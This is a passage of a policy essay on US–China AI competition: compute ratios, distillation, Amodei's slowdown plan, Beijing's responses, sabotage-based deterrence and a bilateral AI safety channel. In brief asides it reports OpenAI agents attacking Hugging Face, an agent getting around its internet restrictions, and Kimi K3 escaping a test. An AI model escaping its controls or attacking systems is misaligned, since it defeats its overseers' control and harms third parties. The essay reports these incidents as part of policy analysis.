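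The estimate starts from chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should by itself be worth a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation wins back 6.5 of them. (The gap between whole countries is smaller. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) gives the United States 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent.)

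Because each step in ability takes several times more compute than the last, the lead depends on the ratio between the two sides, R, roughly as

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂ R

With R at 16, this gives a lead of 13 months before distillation, and each halving of American compute shortens it by 3.25 months. If American developers gave up half their compute, that lead would fall to 9.75 months. The actual lead would be about three months if distillation still closed 6.5 months of the gap, or nearly five if it closed half the gap. Giving up three-quarters could erase the lead or leave about three months of it, on the same two assumptions. This rough calculation from ChinaTalk's figures fits the article's judgement that restricting compute would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

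ChinaTalk also considers a milder step, in which American companies keep building models but test each one for longer before release. If they held every model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to distil during that time, and the true gap, counting unreleased models, might stay the same or even widen. Chinese companies would probably still gain sales, because customers can only use models that have been released.

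The 6.5-month estimate is the weak point in this argument. The Institute for Progress based it partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, in which DeepSeek had full access to the teacher model. The figure may also be falling. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, an American slowdown would no longer slow China much, but China would be starting from further behind.

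mtslive, in *America First*, notices that some people hold two views that don't fit together easily: that China copies its progress from American models, and that it would overtake the United States if American models stopped improving. Both can be true at different times. A developer that copies can catch up to the leader's last model, and the copying doesn't help it after that. From there it needs its own research and its own chips, which is why the length of the slowdown matters so much.

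### Amodei's proposal and Trump's reply

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which he thinks has sped up progress drastically since the summer. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also worried him, because within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaves just as badly might be able to take over the internet. He did not support a pause in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but he believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

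His plan has three parts:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

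Amodei suggests four levels of agreement with Beijing, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep controls on chips and supports measures against model theft and distillation. He says a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world".

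This is consistent with Anthropic's earlier position. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States can control. In the rule's terms, chip controls are meant to make C small enough that American companies can slow down even if China doesn't. The controls also benefit Anthropic commercially by holding back its competitors.

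But the controls make it harder to get Beijing's agreement. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual deal. That threat works only if Washington would ease the pressure in return for an agreement. Amodei wants both Chinese cooperation and an enduring American lead, but it is hard to see what Beijing would gain from agreeing to those terms.

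Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A somewhat better model wouldn't obviously lead to military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances. On this view, a Chinese lead would do less harm than Amodei believes.

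Trump's reply implies that C is enormous. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to ABC News, and the next day he warned that slowing down could let China pass the United States, KPBS reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. If that is right, hardly any risk of Chinese cheating would be acceptable. In November, Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also conceded the technology had "some bad elements".

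Trump's argument is strongest against a long halt and much weaker against cheap precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers rules that would require the biggest companies to publish their safety policies, test whether their models can hack infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and report the results to the government. These measures cost little compared with training a flagship model, so they can hardly decide which country leads.

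### How Beijing answered

China's foreign ministry did not reject cooperation on AI safety. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should cooperate, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. A harsher editorial in the Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* wrongly attributes the "playbook" line to Xi Jinping. The editorial also accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from setting the rules for AI. His plan would look that way from Beijing, since the democratic countries would agree on limits first and approach China afterwards.

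The most revealing reply may have been an essay on the dangers of AI that didn't mention Amodei. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, published it on 13 September. He warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk, and that foreign intelligence agencies were using AI to collect Chinese data. KPBS reports that he also described a threat to China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". According to ABC News, he has called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks.

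Chen worries mostly about who will control the models, whereas Amodei fears that nobody will. A minister who shared Chen's fears would be glad if American companies slowed down and see little reason for Chinese ones to do the same. He might still support tight controls at home, because a model that escaped its developer could also threaten the Party's control.

### Is China trying to win the same race?

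Some analysts think Beijing wouldn't try very hard to exploit a US slowdown because it has other priorities. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the word "race" hides differences between the two countries' aims. It says Chinese policymakers have strong reasons to focus on making their own chips, lowering costs and using less computing power, and that China leads in physical AI, such as robots, while the United States leads in large agentic models. Official policy supports this view. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for AI use by industry and the public, including 70 per cent adoption of certain devices and agents by 2027, but no target for building AGI.

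Alvin Wang Graylin goes further in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, calling the belief that China would race on to victory if America slowed down "complete BS".

Others disagree. Sihao Huang, who studies Chinese AI, told 80,000 Hours in an older interview that the Chinese government was strongly motivated to win the technology race and that engineers in Shenzhen were anxious to catch up. He said engineers at Western companies mostly worried about nearby American competitors.

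Both sides have good evidence, partly because one is looking at the government and the other at Chinese companies. The government's published plans are about using AI, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu has said much the same. China could exploit an American slowdown without a government AGI programme, as long as Beijing left these companies alone. A government's priorities can also change quickly if it believes a rival is about to win, so Beijing's 2025 plans are a weak guide to what it would do with a chance to take the lead.

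### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If neither country trusts the other to slow down, each could threaten to stop the other by force. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a form of this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and escalating, if necessary, to physical attacks on data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter every country from seeking such dominance.

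The idea is attractive because it reduces what a country can gain by racing, so it does not depend on trust or generosity. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also had good reason to look for something stronger than promises. In a passage quoted by *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), they warned that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

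*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 essay by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, argues that a country would struggle to know when to attack a rival's AI project. Satellites can detect a missile silo, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes, as The New Indian Express puts it. A country might attack too late, or attack a harmless project.

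Sabotage might also achieve little. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a cyberattack that ruins a run may set them back only days. Destroying the data center would set them back much further, but it would be an attack on another nuclear power's territory.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players represent governments and AI companies. Countries that were behind often started a conflict near the end of the game to stop the leader from locking in its power and values, even when the leader had been careful about safety. Players also tended to portray China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States. Their choices don't predict what real governments would do, but they suggest that threatening sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. Zhou Hongyi's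 idea of cyber deterrence carries less of this risk because it threatens to retaliate for attacks, not to sabotage research.

### What Chinese developers did during the American pauses

Pauses by American companies this summer offered a small test of restraint. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in late September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and that it shelved a model planned for October.

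No leading Chinese developer is publicly known to have paused in response. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, in the middle of the first pause, and Chinese companies released 16 models in September. A September episode of ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* describes Z.ai and Moonshot as still "turning the crank".

This looks like exploitation, but the test was very weak. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, two weeks of lost progress comes to

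14 × 2 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.5 points

which is far too little to tempt anyone to change plans. The American companies were dealing with their own safety failures and had not asked anybody to join them. OpenAI also began to roll out a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so customers and competitors hardly saw a slowdown. And the models that Chinese companies released in September must have been in preparation for months.

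Some Chinese developers became more careful about what they released. Z.ai briefly delayed GLM-5.3's weights, and Moonshot and Tencent reduced their models' hacking ability. They may have been responding to the American accidents or to pressure from Beijing. They limited what their models could be used for but kept developing them at full speed. This may be the kind of matching the United States can realistically hope for at present.

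### What the two governments have agreed

Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade talks in the United States in September. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had held separate AI talks with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

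Days later Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Analysts quoted in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the channel might matter more in the long run than the summit's trade agreements. Bessent has since said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expects the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report of his speech.

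The channel makes sense under the race models, because news of a serious accident could make both governments more afraid of the next one. But neither government has said what counts as serious. It isn't clear that either country would have had to tell the other when OpenAI's agents attacked an American company in July, or when Kimi K3 escaped from a test without attacking anyone. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

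The next exchange was due by November but was still pending on 17 November, and no report of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December. Officials may have met without announcing it, or may have counted the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November as the exchange.

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed at that meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The two countries made a similar promise in November 2024, when they agreed not to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Neither side gives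 up much by making such promises, since neither general staff wants to lose control of its own weapons and neither side can easily check the other.

A limit on the pace of development would be much harder to verify. Amodei takes the Cold War Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as a model, but those agreements capped missiles, which satellites can count. The New Indian Express suggests that the 1963 test ban treaty is a better guide. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where the other side could not reliably detect them. On that precedent, the first real limits on AI would cover things that outsiders can see, such as very large data centres. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reviews verification methods and concludes that slowing down alone doesn't work without them.

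Washington's other policies also make cooperation harder. The rule on rented computing power is dated the same day as the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent's Treasury, which also leads the AI talks, was involved in it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute had identified the problem in September. If the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting China's access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

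### How Beijing could retaliate

Unlike a slowdown by American companies, a decision by Washington to withhold chips or models gives Beijing something to retaliate against. Beijing has often responded to such measures by restricting something Americans need.

Beijing's strongest means of retaliation is restricting mineral exports. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it answered new US tariffs by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The effects reached American factories within weeks, and Ford had to stop production at a Chicago plant for lack of magnets.

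Twice in 2025, Washington made concessions on technology after pressure of this kind. It restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May and lifted the restriction in July, after Beijing agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. In late September, BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Beijing announced broad new controls on rare earths ten days later, and within weeks each government had agreed to suspend its measure for a year. Beijing could reasonably expect the same method to work against the November rule.

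Beijing can use sanctions lists to target individual companies. In October 2024 it sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio over sales to Taiwan, which cut off its supply of Chinese batteries and forced it to ration batteries to customers. In March 2025 it barred Illumina from exporting its gene-sequencing machines to China.

Beijing can also close its market to American companies. In May 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the memory-chip maker Micron, and in December 2024 it opened a competition investigation into Nvidia. But this would put little pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI, which offer no direct service in China. Beijing would instead have to hurt a company like Apple or Tesla and hope that it complained in Washington.

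Retaliation has drawbacks for China too. Foreign manufacturers have been looking for minerals elsewhere since 2025, and each new Chinese export restriction gives them another reason to pay for mines and refineries outside China. Beijing also has a trade truce to protect. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that the two leaders plan to meet again in Miami in December. It describes friction over chips at the Shenzhen meeting but no Chinese countermeasure. If data centres in South-East Asia start turning Chinese customers away in February and Washington has granted few licences by then, Beijing will have more reason to restrict mineral exports.
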